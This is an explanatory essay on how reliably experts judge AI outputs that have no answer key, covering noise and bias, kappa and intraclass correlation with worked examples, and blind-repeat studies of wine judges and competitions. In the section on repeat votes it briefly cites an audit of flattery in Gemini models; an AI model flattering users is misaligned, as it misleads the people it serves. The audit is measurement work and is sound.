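# How reliable experts are when only they can judge AI work

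## Why some AI work can only be judged by experts, and how their disagreement is measured

Expert evaluation means asking qualified people how good a piece of work is. AI developers rely on it for outputs that have no answer key, such as a reply to a patient, a legal memo or a design. The results are only as reliable as the experts' judgments, and experts often disagree with one another and sometimes with their own earlier judgments.

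One patient on a telemedicine site asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. A doctor answered no. The condition usually comes from a collapsed lung and is treated with a drainage tube between the ribs. An AI language model answered that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. No program can mark these replies, because there is no stored answer to compare them with, and most patients can't tell which is better. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), four physicians sorted 150 AI replies into medically sound and doubtful ones. About a hundred members of the public then rated a mixture of AI and doctors' replies without knowing who had written which. They found the doubtful AI replies about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' replies. The study used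 an early language model, but its finding is about the readers. *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education* found a similar pattern when it compared answers about inflammatory bowel disease. Physicians thought the doctors' answers were more accurate, while patients slightly favored ChatGPT's.

When there is no other way to check an AI's work, experts have to judge it. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health. One of them said of the task in an interview, "There's no blood test for a good response."

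Plenty of AI work can be checked without expert judgment. A unit test runs a piece of code and compares the result with the expected one. A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes how developers use such automatic marks to train models on mathematics and programming, and notes that the method depends on a verifiable right answer. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of grading methods, the vast majority of real-world tasks lack such an answer. Often, only part of an output can be checked without an expert. For example, a clerk can look up whether the cases in a legal memo exist, but it takes a lawyer to judge whether the argument is good.

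### Self-consistency, agreement and accuracy

Noise is unwanted variation in judgements of the same item. Bias is an error in one direction, whether in one judge or shared by many. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein popularised the distinction in their book *Noise* (2021), and Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, illustrate it with cancer doctors who outline a tumour on a scan. If all of them leave out the same edge of the tumour, that is bias. If their outlines scatter around its true border, that is noise. The two add up in a simple way:

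mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose a memo deserves 6 out of 10 and three judges give it 7, 8 and 9. Their errors are 1, 2 and 3, and the average of the squared errors is 4.67. The average error, or bias, is 2, and its square accounts for 4 of the 4.67. The other 0.67 comes from the scatter of the judges' scores around their own average. If all three had given the memo an 8, they would have agreed perfectly, but their average squared error would still have been 4.

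Studies of judges measure three things. Self-consistency is how closely one judge's second verdict on an item matches the first. Agreement between judges is how closely different judges' verdicts on the same item match. Accuracy is how often a verdict matches an answer known independently of the judges. Researchers use "reliability" for both self-consistency and agreement, so a high reliability figure means little unless the reader knows which one was measured.

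A judge can be consistent and still wrong. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, compares this to a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. Judges can also agree with each other and all be wrong. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from schools. Observers who count pupils as engaged only when they raise a hand will agree very well, but they will all miss engaged pupils who stay quiet.

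Judges can also be self-consistent and still disagree with each other. One of the psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues gave high marks for "boundaries" only when a reply stated outright that it came from an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the reply did not pose as therapy and suggested professional help. The first psychiatrist gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that the second gave a 4. Each could apply the same rule next month and repeat every score, and they would disagree just as much. Nobody in the study rated a reply twice, so their actual self-consistency is unknown, and whether such a difference counts as error is disputed. More rarely, judges can agree with each other but not with their own earlier scores. If all judges see the items in the same order, and the order sways them, they may agree within a session and contradict themselves in the next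 one, when the order changes.

How much experts agree also depends on what they are asked. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, three evaluators of differing experience compared physicians' advice on medicines with a chatbot's. Each evaluator preferred the physician's reply in at least 97% of 70 cases, and their agreement on this was 0.943 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. Their agreement on which replies contained factual errors was only 0.486. One evaluator found errors in 33% of the chatbot's replies and another in 56%.

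Accuracy is more demanding than the other two, because accurate judges must also mostly agree with each other and with their own earlier verdicts. If two judges are each right on 90% of pass/fail decisions, they can disagree on at most 20%. For the same reason, inconsistency limits accuracy. A judge who passes an item once and fails it the next time was wrong one of those times, so a judge who reverses 20% of pass/fail verdicts was wrong at least 10% of the time over the two rounds. For numerical scores, classical test theory gives a similar limit. If a judge's first and second scores correlate at 0.5, and the fluctuations are random, neither set can correlate with true quality at more than the square root of 0.5, or about 0.71.

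A blind repeat, which means showing a judge the same item again without saying so, is useful because it sets an upper limit on accuracy without an answer key. Even high agreement sets no lower limit, because the judges may share a bias. Only a known-answer test, which uses items whose true status the organisers know and the judges do not, can rule out a shared bias.

### Three components of noise

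Noise has components that call for different remedies. In the invented example below, three judges score four AI-written memos from 1 to 10. Some weeks later, Judge B scores them again without knowing they are repeats.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Mean of A, B and C | Judge B, blind repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo 1 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Memo 2 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Memo 3 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
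| Memo 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Mean | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

Judge A averages 7 and Judge C averages 5, a difference in severity that Kahneman and his co-authors call level noise. It does little harm when every judge scores every memo and only the ranking matters, but a good deal when each memo goes to one judge. With a pass mark of 6, for example, memo 3 passes if A reads it and fails if C does.

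Severity does not explain all the disagreement in the table. Judge B scores memo 1 three points above memo 2, while Judge C scores it one point below. A stable disagreement about which items are better is called a pattern difference. Subtracting the expected score from the actual score isolates it. The expected score is the memo's mean plus the judge's mean minus the overall mean, which for Judge C and memo 1 is 8 + 5 − 6 = 7. C gave a 6, one point lower than expected.

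Some of what is left over may not be stable, however. Judge B gave memo 1 a 9 on the first reading and a 7 on the second, when B ranked it level with memo 2. This is occasion variation, a change in one judge's verdict on the same item from one time to the next. Without the last column of the table, nobody could tell how much of B's enthusiasm for memo 1 was a stable preference and how much was occasion variation.

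Real panels show the same components. The three psychiatrists' average scores were 4.19, 3.76 and 3.64 on a five-point scale, a clear difference in severity. But the psychiatrist who was strictest on boundaries and empathy gave the highest marks of the three on both scales for potential harm. Jafari and colleagues interpret those marks as seeing more danger in the replies, but their printed rubric gives a 5 to a reply with no foreseeable harm, which suggests that this psychiatrist saw less danger.

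Most studies cannot separate pattern noise from occasion noise because they don't have experts judge the same work twice. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examined 60,896 verdicts in which 186 physicians marked AI medical replies as meeting or not meeting written criteria. Differences in physicians' severity accounted for 2.4% of the variation, and differences between the criteria for 15.8%. The paper attributes the other 81.8% to pattern and occasion noise combined, but that figure is better read as an upper limit. The model has a term for the physician and a term for the criterion but none for the individual reply, so the 81.8% also includes real differences in quality between replies.

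Repeat votes are easy to collect from AI judges. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery in Google's Gemini models, used AI judges to score 1,200 responses, with repeat votes from the same judge. Differences between responses explained 67.2% of the variation in the votes. Of the remaining third, 46% was occasion variation within a judge, and differences in severity and pattern together made up about half. Asking one judge three times would have reduced only the occasion variation. There is no reason to expect the same proportions in human experts, but a study of them would need the same design.

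### Percent agreement and kappa

Percent agreement is the share of items on which judges give the same verdict. With a pass mark of 6, Judge A passes memos 1, 2 and 3, and Judge B passes memos 1 and 2. They agree on three memos out of four, or 75%.

Some of that agreement would occur if both were guessing. Judge A passes 75% of memos and Judge B passes 50%, so by chance they would both pass a memo 37.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.5) and both fail it 12.5% of the time (0.25 × 0.5). Chance agreement is the sum, 50%. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure for two judges, asks how much of the distance between chance and perfection they have covered:

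kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.75 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.5

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance. Judges B and C pass the same memos, so their kappa is 1, even though they scored memo 1 three points apart. Turning scores into categories discards that difference. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to such measures, describes extensions for other designs, including Fleiss' kappa for larger panels and weighted kappa, which gives partial credit when judges' ratings are close on an ordered scale.

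Kappa depends heavily on how many items pass. Here are two invented sets of 100 outputs, each marked by two judges who disagree on ten, with each judge failing five that the other passes.

| | Nearly everything passes | Half passes |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges pass | 89 | 45 |
| Both judges fail | 1 | 45 |
| Judges disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 88.7% | 50% |
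| Kappa | 0.11 | 0.80 |

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and *Measuring agreement among several raters* warns that kappa can even turn negative while observed agreement is high. The low kappa here is fairly easy to explain. Of the eleven outputs in the left-hand column that at least one judge failed, both judges failed only one. If the purpose is to catch bad outputs, the 90% agreement is misleading, because the judges hardly agree on which outputs are bad.

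*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* describes a case from practice in which two examiners checked 60 animal eyes to decide whether the animals were fit for breeding. They agreed on 53 eyes, or 88%. Nearly all the eyes passed, and kappa was 0.18. In a rearranged version of the data, with the same 53 agreements but about as many fails as passes, kappa rose to 0.77.

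The same problem arises when most of the AI output being graded is good, because raters can then agree often by chance. In *Training Therapeutic Judges and Multi-Agent Systems for Human-Aligned Mental Health Support* (2026), three clinicians rated 267 AI therapy replies, and all three agreed 96% of the time on whether a reply was adequate, meaning it scored at least 3 out of 5. But one clinician's ratings averaged 4.69, and three raters who each failed about 1.4% of replies at random would also agree 96% of the time. The paper doesn't report kappa. It reports 100% majority agreement, but this is not evidence of reliability, since at least two of three raters must always agree when there are only two categories.

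For comparison, physicians in the HealthBench data disagreed on 22.5% of cases, with a pass rate of 77%. If each case is treated as a pair of verdicts (94% of them are), chance agreement is about 65% and kappa is roughly 0.36. The clinicians' raw agreement of 96% is much higher than the physicians' 77.5%, but without a kappa for the clinicians, nobody can tell whether they also agreed more after accounting for chance.

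James mentions an alternative to kappa, Gwet's AC1, which is more stable when one category dominates. For the left-hand column above, AC1 is 0.89 and kappa is 0.11. Both figures are correct. AC1 is high because the two judges seldom differ, while kappa is low because they agree poorly on the failures. Readers can calculate both if a study reports the four counts.

### The intraclass correlation

For numerical scores, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items. The first-round scores in the memo table are enough to calculate one.

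1. The memo means differ from the overall mean of 6 by 2, 1, −1 and −2. The squares add up to 10. Multiply by the three judges and divide by 3 (the number of memos less one) to get 10.
2. The judge means differ from 6 by 1, 0 and −1. The squares add up to 2. Multiply by the four memos and divide by 2 (the number of judges less one) to get 4.
3. The squares of the twelve leftovers add up to 8. Divide by 6 (3 × 2, from the two previous steps) to get 1.33.

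The leftover variance, 1.33, also inflates the first two results, so it must be subtracted from each. Real differences between memos have a variance of (10 − 1.33) ÷ 3 = 2.89. Differences in the judges' severity have a variance of (4 − 1.33) ÷ 4 = 0.67. The total is 2.89 + 0.67 + 1.33 = 4.89, so the ICC is 2.89 ÷ 4.89, or 0.59. About 59% of the variation comes from the memos and the rest from the judges.

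On the four repeats, Judge B's scores changed by −2, 1, 0 and 1. Half the average squared change is 0.75, which is a rough estimate of how much of the 1.33 is occasion variation. That leaves about 0.58 for stable pattern differences. A real study would need far more than four repeats by one judge, but it would use the same method.

The ICC comes in several versions that give different values. If only the ranking of the memos matters, the calculation leaves out differences in the judges' severity, and the ICC rises to 0.68. For the average of all three judges' scores, there is less noise and the ICC is 0.81. The same small table therefore has three correct ICCs: 0.59, 0.68 and 0.81. For the psychiatrists, the overall ICC was 0.269 for a single judge and 0.525 for the average of three. Jafari and colleagues interpreted the single-judge figure to mean that about 27% of the variation came from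 true differences between replies.

The ICC is a share of the total variance, so it falls when the items are more alike, even if the judges behave exactly as before. Suppose the four memos' means were each half as far from 6, while every judge kept the same severity and the same leftovers. The variance between memos would drop from 2.89 to 0.39, and the ICC from 0.59 to 0.16. The typical error of a single score would still be 1.4 points, the square root of 0.67 + 1.33.

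In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026), six senior diabetes specialists rated 288 replies to patients' questions, half written by an AI system and half by clinicians. Three specialists rated each reply. The ICC for a single rater was 0.272 across all the replies, but 0.154 within the AI replies and 0.045 within the clinicians' replies. The AI replies scored 0.78 points higher on average, and much of the raters' agreement came from that gap. Replies within each group differed less from one another. For clinical accuracy, which a patient might care about most, the ICC across all the replies was only 0.087.

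A low ICC can therefore mean that the judges are noisy or that the items are similar, and the ICC alone is not enough to tell which. This will matter more as AI systems improve, because even a careful panel will have a low ICC when all the replies are similarly competent. It helps to have the noise in scale points as well, since the ICC is a measure of whether these judges can rank these outputs, and the 1.4 points are needed to estimate how far off a single score might be.

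Few studies of AI output include blind repeats or known-answer tests, so most measure how much experts agree with each other but not whether each expert is consistent or accurate. Wine judges, authenticators and trade assessors also give trained opinions that no instrument can replace. Researchers and organisers in those fields have run repeats, known-answer tests and retests that could provide the missing evidence.

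## How often wine judges agree with themselves in blind repeats

Wine competitions are a convenient place to test whether judges agree with themselves, because a judge tastes dozens of unlabelled wines in a day and the organisers can serve the same wine twice without the judge knowing. Robert Hodgson ran such a test at the California State Fair for four years, and researchers in Australia collected similar data over 15 years from a course for new judges.

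### The California State Fair

*An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) tested between 65 and 70 judges a year from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four judges received 30 glasses served together, including sets of three poured from the same bottle. A perfectly consistent judge would have given all three glasses in a set the same score.

State Fair judges rate a wine alone, discuss it with their panel, and then rate it again (Bodington, 2023, *A maximum entropy estimate of uncertainty about a wine rating*). Hodgson counted only the scores from before the discussion. The later scores could have reflected the opinions of the other three judges.

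About 10% of the judges kept their scores for a repeated wine within one medal range. Another 10% gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold, or wider, at least once. The typical judge's scores for one wine had a standard deviation of 3.6 points on a scale from 80 to 100. If the scores follow a bell curve, two scores for the same wine would differ by about 4 points on average, and by more than 7 points about one time in six.

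One judge scored the same wine 80, 90 and 96. The mean is 88.7, and the scores differ from it by 8.7, 1.3 and 7.3 points. The squares of those differences add up to 130.7. Dividing by 2, one less than the number of scores, gives a variance of 65.3. Its square root is the standard deviation, 8.1 points.

A single wine is thin evidence about a judge, so the usual practice is to pool several. The pooled standard deviation is the square root of the average variance across the repeated wines:

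pooled standard deviation = √[(variance for wine 1 + variance for wine 2 + …) ÷ number of wines]

If this judge had tasted four wines in triplicate and given each of the other three the same score every time, the pooled figure would be √(65.3 ÷ 4), or 4.0, which is still worse than the typical 3.6. With typical noise on the other three, it would be 5.1. One widely scattered set of scores has a large effect because variance is calculated from squared differences.

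The scores for a repeated wine were identical about 18% of the time, mostly when the judge had rejected the wine. Some later papers report this figure as the share of repeats that received the same medal, which is a much easier standard to meet. Hodgson concluded that judges are more consistent about what they dislike than about what they like. The scale may partly explain this. As Bodington describes it, the State Fair's ten-step version has nine grades of medal and only one for no award, so a judge can change their mind about how bad a wine is and still give it the same rating.

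Hodgson also ran an analysis of variance on 65 panels, dividing the variation in scores among its sources as in the memo example. Each judge scored each repeated wine three times, so the analysis could also separate pattern differences from occasion variation. In 30 of the 65 panels, the wine was the only significant factor. In the other 35, either the judges' severity or their individual preferences also had a significant effect, or the differences between the wines were not significant. The count of 30 may be too high, because four judges can differ in severity without the difference reaching statistical significance.

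### Whether some judges are reliably better

A judge's consistency in one year did not predict their consistency in the next. Among the 26 judges Hodgson could compare across years, the correlation was −0.01, which suggests that consistency was not a stable skill.

With only 26 judges, however, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.4 and 0.4. Each judge's consistency is also hard to measure with four triplicates, because a judge whose true standard deviation is 3.6 could easily come out at 2.7 one year and 4.5 the next. A test of this size could therefore miss real differences between judges. Bodington, summarizing the wider literature, says that some judges do rate more consistently than others. Hodgson's result is better evidence that one year's test is unreliable than that no judges are consistent.

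Long experience doesn't seem to guarantee consistency. *Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges* (Hodgson and Cao, 2014) applied a repeat test to the results of a major competition. Few judges passed, and many of those who failed were very experienced.

### How far a second rating moves

A standard deviation measures the size of the noise but reveals little about how it is distributed among judges. *The Distribution of Ratings Assigned to Blind Replicates* (Bodington, 2017) examined four tastings that included blind repeats. About a third of judges came within one rank of perfect consistency, and two thirds within two ranks. Their ratings of repeats were closer together than would be likely by chance. Hodgson supplied the State Fair data for this work, so it is only partly independent of his own study.

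In the 2023 paper, Bodington puts the average standard deviation for one judge and one wine within a flight at about 1.3 categories out of ten. The ten categories are no award, then bronze, silver and gold, each with a minus, plain and plus grade. Choosing among them at random would give a standard deviation of about 2.9, so the average judge's ratings vary less than half as much. That comparison makes the judges look a little too good, because a guesser who knew which awards were common would have a standard deviation below 2.9.

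The 1.3 also suggests that Hodgson's 10% of judges might have passed the test even if every judge were equally noisy. If a judge rates a wine a plain silver on average, and the ratings scatter in a bell curve, the judge has a 75% chance of giving it some grade of silver on any one tasting and a 42% chance of doing so three times in a row. The chance of staying within silver on every tasting is 18% for two such wines tasted three times each, and 8% for three wines. Equal noise would also fit with the finding that consistent judges did not stay consistent from one year to the next.

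Writers on wine judging also cite a different 10% figure. In *Rate the Raters*, Bodington (2021) studied the ratings that 54 judges gave to 2,811 competition wines and could not distinguish about 10% of the judges from random raters. The study used correlations between ratings, not blind repeats, so a judge with unusual but perfectly stable tastes could also have looked random.

### The Australian course

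The Australian Wine Research Institute runs a four-day course for people who want to judge at wine shows. Gawel and Godden (2008), in *Evaluation of the consistency of wine quality assessments from expert wine tasters*, used 15 years of data from the course, covering 571 tasters. Three quarters of them were winemakers, and the rest were traders, researchers and journalists. The organisers hid test wines and their duplicates in large flights. The tasters knew the organisers were measuring their consistency, but not which wines they were using to do it. They scored overall quality on a 20-point scale and could weigh the aspects of a wine however they liked.

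The average correlation between a taster's first and second scores was 0.45 for red wines and 0.35 for whites. Two thirds of the tasters had a statistically significant correlation for reds, and half did for whites. In classical test theory, the correlation between a taster's scores and true quality cannot exceed the square root of the correlation between the taster's repeated scores, so a taster with these averages could reach at most 0.67 for reds and 0.59 for whites.

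A correlation ignores any change that affects all the scores equally, so a taster who gave every wine two more points the second time would have a perfect correlation but would still have changed some of the medals. Gawel and Godden therefore also measured the size of the difference between the two scores and how often both fell in the same quality category. Tasters did better on these measures than on correlation. Most were consistent by the first, and agreement on categories ranged from moderate to very high.

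Small differences between repeat scores can be a sign of caution, though. Australian judges use only about seven of the 20 points, according to the participant notes for the Australian Wine Research Institute's *Advanced Wine Assessment Course* (2022). A taster who gave every wine 15 or 16 would always score a repeat within a point of the first score, but would be no use as a judge because the scores would barely separate the wines. Gawel and Godden checked for this by comparing the variation between wines with the variation between repeats, and found that most tasters were consistent while still giving different wines clearly different scores.

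The course now uses a 100-point scale, with bronze and silver ranges that are each five points wide. It tells participants that an average difference of less than 4 points between repeats is desirable. Bronze runs from 85 to 89, so a 4-point rise would turn any bronze score except 85 into a silver. A taster close to the course's target could therefore change the medal on many repeats. The typical State Fair judge, with an average difference of about 4 points, would also be near that target.

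The two studies used different tests, which may explain why the Australians appeared to do better than the Californians. Staying within one medal range on all the repeats, the Californian test, is much harder than having a significant correlation, the Australian one. The institute also now picks its test wines to cover a wide range of quality, which raises a correlation just as it raises an ICC. In *How Expert are "Expert" Wine Judges?*, Hodgson (2009) applied a single standard to both groups. He proposed that an expert should reach 0.7 on weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that gives partial credit for near misses. Fewer than 30% of the judges in either study reached that threshold, though where to set it is a matter of choice.

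Gawel and Godden also combined the scores of three tasters at a time. The combined scores were more consistent than those of single tasters for red wines, but the improvement for whites was less clear. Cowey and Travis, who also worked at the institute, wrote in *Practical sensory evaluation in the winery* (2008) that groups of three greatly reduced the variation among individual tasters, but they did not mention the weaker result for whites.

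Averaging might help with some wines more than others because it shrinks both a judge's variation from one tasting to the next and any stable preference the other judges don't share. If three tasters each had a repeat correlation of 0.45, their average would have a repeat correlation of 0.71 if their tastes were identical, but only 0.45 if their tastes had nothing in common. The improvement might be clearer for reds because the tasters agreed more about them, but the repeat scores alone cannot establish that.

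### What a blind repeat can show

Blind repeats measure a judge's noise imperfectly. In *Stochastic error and biases remain in blind wine ratings* (2023), Bodington notes that air and temperature can change a wine between glasses, so part of the difference between two scores may come from the wine. The form that State Fair judges received in 2019 listed each wine's grape variety, vintage, alcohol and residual sugar. If a judge sees the same details beside all three glasses, those details could make the three scores more alike.

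The time between repeats also matters. Hodgson's triplicates were all in one flight, so his figure of 3.6 points excludes day-to-day changes in a judge. Brien and colleagues compared same-day with next-day repeats in 1987, and the Australian course repeats wines both within a flight and across days. The longer interval is more relevant to most uses of expert judgement, because the question is usually whether an item would have received the same verdict on another occasion.

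Another risk of a short interval is that the judge may recognise the item. This seems to be a small problem with wine. The institute advises its participants not to look for the repeats because, in its experience, that strategy fails. Text is easier to remember, so a lawyer who read an AI-written memo in the morning would probably recognise it in the afternoon and might repeat the earlier score, which would make the lawyer look more consistent than he or she is.

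Blind repeats can't show whether any of the scores was right. Gawel and Godden suspected that tasters were more consistent on reds because they could use depth of colour as a sign of quality. Colour does correlate with flavour, so this habit may often lead to a sensible score, but a taster who relied on it too much would overrate every dark wine on every repeat. Expectations can have the same effect. Bodington describes an experiment by Robert Ashton in which judges rated New Jersey wines higher when told the wines came from California. Judges told this twice might well have given the same inflated rating both times, and a repeat test would have counted them as consistent.

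### Whether palate fatigue makes wine a special case

If tired palates caused most of the noise in wine scores, we could learn little from the scores about lawyers or doctors who grade text, because reading doesn't dull the senses the way tasting does.

This kind of fatigue is real. According to the institute's notes, the nose stops noticing a constant smell, and tasters should take a 30-second break between sniffs. Astringency, the drying sensation that tannin causes, instead builds up from one red wine to the next. Cowey and Travis recommend no more than six or seven wines in a session, but Hodgson's flights had 30. In 2009 the State Fair gave its judges smaller flights and fewer wines a day to improve reliability, according to *Wine competitions are they a hoax* (2009), a column by one of the judges. The columnist thought the changes improved the competition but gave no figures.

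The Australian results partly test the objection. Gawel and Godden found that tasters scored reds more consistently than whites, whereas palate fatigue should have the opposite effect, since astringency accumulates mainly with reds. The comparison is imperfect because colour may have helped the tasters with reds more than astringency hurt them. Still, the greater consistency for reds would be surprising if palate fatigue were the main source of noise.

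Several other causes of noise in wine scores are unrelated to the sense of taste. According to the institute's notes, mental fatigue plays a large role when people taste many wines. Judges also adjust their standards to the wines around them, so a fairly poor wine scores lower after a run of good ones than it would alone. Medal thresholds affect scores too. In a sample of 8,400 ratings, Bodington and a colleague found that scores bunched just below the cut-offs for bronze, silver and gold, where a change of about a point is enough to change the medal. A person grading a long series of AI replies against a pass mark could be affected by all three. The psychiatrists who rated 360 AI replies about mental health, for example, had to keep to the same standard throughout.

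Order also affects judges in other fields. Bodington cites Wändi Bruine de Bruin, who found that a performer's position in singing and figure skating competitions influenced the marks, whether the jury marked each performance straight away or waited until the end. This effect is a bias if the order is always the same, but it becomes noise when the same performance could have come early or late.

Wine judging may be noisier than most expert judgment. Ashton's review of several professions found that wine judges were less consistent with themselves than experts in other fields. A reader can also reread a difficult paragraph as often as necessary, while a taster's first sip changes the palate for the second. The 3.6 points and the correlation of 0.45 therefore shouldn't be applied directly to AI work, where they are more likely to overstate the noise than to understate it. But some noise would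 remain even without tasting, since fingerprint and handwriting examiners also reverse some of their own decisions in repeat tests, even though they can look at the same marks for as long as they like.

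## How far competitions and critics agree with each other

Blind repeats show how much one judge's verdict on a wine varies between tastings. Competitions provide evidence every year on whether different judges would give the same wine a medal, because many producers enter a wine in several competitions.

### Thirteen competitions in one year

*An Analysis of the Concordance Among 13 U.S. Wine Competitions* (Hodgson, 2009) compared the results for 4,167 wines entered in 2003. The average correlation between pairs of competitions was 0.11, so one competition's results accounted for roughly 1% (0.11 squared) of the variation in another's.

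Of these wines, 2,440 were entered in more than three competitions, and 1,142 of those won at least one gold medal. But 957 of the gold-medal wines, or 84%, won nothing in at least one other competition. The organiser of the Los Angeles County Fair's wine contest called the findings "hogwash", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Findings of wine contest study hard for critics to swallow*.

The 84% is weaker evidence of disagreement than it sounds, because a wine that enters many competitions has many chances to win nothing. Suppose a fine wine has an 80% chance of some award at any competition. If it wins gold at one and enters five others, the chance that it wins nothing in at least one of those five is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵).

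Hodgson's analysis of repeated golds is harder to dismiss. He counted each wine's golds and found that winning one did not detectably change its chance of winning another. If 100 equally good wines each entered four competitions, with a 15% chance of gold at each, about 52 would win no gold, 37 would win one, 10 two and one three or more. Nearly half would win at least one gold, close to the 47% in Hodgson's data, even though no wine was better than the rest. If judges could recognise the better wines, more wines would win three or four golds and more would win none.

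Ginsburgh and Zang (2013), in *Ranking wines using the Shapley value*, quote Hodgson's conclusion that the likelihood of a gold medal can be "statistically explained by chance alone". Such a test can miss a small effect, so it doesn't prove that chance is the whole explanation. De Nicolò and Dubois (2025), in *Quality Certification under Uncertainty*, go too far in extending the result from golds to all medals and calling the awards primarily random. An average correlation of 0.11 is small, but with this many wines it is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

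### Rules, bottles and rivals

A wine can also win different medals because competitions have different rules. De Nicolò and Dubois compared five of the largest international competitions. The table uses their figures to show what the same score would win at each.

| Competition | 80 points | 85 points | 90 points | 95 points | Entries that win a medal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decanter World Wine Awards | nothing | nothing | silver | gold | 82% |
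| Mundus Vini | nothing | silver | gold | grand gold | 30% |
| International Wine Challenge | nothing | bronze | silver | gold | 71% |
| International Wine & Spirit Competition | silver | silver | gold | gold | 83% |
| Concours Mondial de Bruxelles | nothing | silver | gold | grand gold | 30% |

Mundus Vini and the Brussels competition follow international rules that cap medals at 30% of entries. If more than 30% reach the medal score, the lowest-scoring of them lose their medals, so a wine's result can depend on how other entries score.

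Rules like these can make competitions disagree even when their judges agree perfectly. Suppose two competitions rank the same wines in the same order, but one gives medals to the top 30% and the other to the top 83%. Then 53% of the wines will win a medal at one and nothing at the other, and kappa for whether a wine wins a medal will be only 0.16.

However, different rules do not explain well why a wine wins gold at one competition and nothing at another. If the two competitions rank the wines identically, this can happen only if the second gives fewer medals in total than the first gives golds. Even the strictest competitions in the table give medals to 30% of entries. Hodgson's 13 competitions had their own rules, but most would have had to be much stricter than these for the rules to explain his results.

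The wine may also change from one competition to the next. Bodington points out that temperature and exposure to air matter less when a panel shares a bottle than when judges taste at different times. Serving order also varies. He cites research in which knowledgeable tasters were more likely than novices to be swayed by whether a wine came first or last. Some judges have told him that officials asked them for more gold medals to keep entrants happy, though he knew of no published analysis of how this pressure affects results.

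Large competitions add further noise because they divide the wines among juries. A wine that goes to a severe jury will score lower than it would have with a more lenient one, which reduces the correlation with other competitions even if every jury ranks its own wines well.

The medals alone don't show how much each of these causes contributed, but ratings from a single competition offer a clue. At the California State Fair in 2019, correlations between two judges' ratings of the same wines were mostly between 0.3 and 0.7, according to Bodington. A competition's result combines several judges' opinions, so it should be less noisy than one judge's rating, yet the competitions Hodgson studied correlated at only 0.11. So much of the disagreement between competitions probably came from something other than the judges' individual tastes. The comparison is rough, because the State Fair ratings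 may have been recorded after the judges discussed the wines, which would have made the ratings more alike.

### The 1976 Paris tasting

When everyone tastes the same wines in the same room, most of these other causes disappear. In 1976 the British wine merchant Steven Spurrier brought together eleven judges, most of them French, to compare Californian and French wines. The judges tasted ten whites and ten reds (Gergaud, Ginsburgh and Moreno, 2020). Californian wines came first in both groups, which made the tasting famous.

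The judges agreed only modestly. The ICC was 0.22 for the reds and 0.36 for the whites, so most of the variation in scores came from the judges rather than the wines. The three psychiatrists who rated AI replies about mental health had a similar single-judge ICC of 0.27. The Paris figures are imprecise because each group had only ten wines, and the gap between reds and whites may be due to chance. Bodington adds that nobody has disclosed the serving order. If all the judges tasted in the same order, any effect of position would have made their scores more alike without making them more accurate.

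The Paris organisers ranked the wines by adding up the judges' scores, and many competitions still do. In *Wine stars and bars*, Bodington argues that these sums are an unreliable guide to both the wines' relative merit and the judges' agreement. For example, three judges who score from 1 to 10 can reach a total of 18 in 73 ways, including 6, 6 and 6 or 1, 7 and 10. If a competition publishes only totals, readers can't tell whether every judge found a wine decent or some loved it and others rejected it.

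Statisticians can try to separate consensus from chance by fitting a model to the judges' rankings. In a simple model, some verdicts follow an order that all judges share, and the rest are random. Suppose 70% of judges prefer wine A to wine B. If 40% of the verdicts follow a shared preference for A and the other 60% are random, half of the random verdicts will also favour A, adding 30% to make the observed 70%.

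The same 70% could also arise without any chance, if seven judges in ten always prefer A and the other three always prefer B. Unless the model allows for different groups of judges, it treats a stable minority taste as randomness. Repeating the comparison blind with the same judges would distinguish the two cases, because judges who chose partly by chance would often change their answers.

### Prominent critics

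Critics who write for wine publications seem to agree with each other more than competitions do. Stuen, Miller and Stone (2015), in *An Analysis of Wine Critic Consensus*, compared leading American publications' ratings of 853 wines from Washington and California. They found moderately high correlations between most pairs of publications, similar to those Robert Ashton had found among critics of red Bordeaux.

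One possible reason is that some critics can see the label. Critics who expect a famous estate to make great wine may rate it highly regardless of how it tastes. But Stuen and colleagues found no relation between how much publications agreed and whether their critics tasted blind, which counts against the label as the main explanation. Critics who taste blind may still know the region and vintage, though, and the prestige of either could influence their scores.

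The critics' correlations could also be higher because the wines they reviewed varied more in quality than those producers send to competitions. A single critic may also apply standards more consistently than a competition that divides its wines among many juries. The higher correlations therefore do not establish that critics are better judges.

### Wine compared with other professions

Ashton's 2012 review, *Reliability and consensus of experienced wine judges*, compared published results for wine judges with those for six other professions. The figures are average correlations.

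| | Wine judges | Lowest of the six other professions | Highest of the six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Agreement between judges | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.75 |

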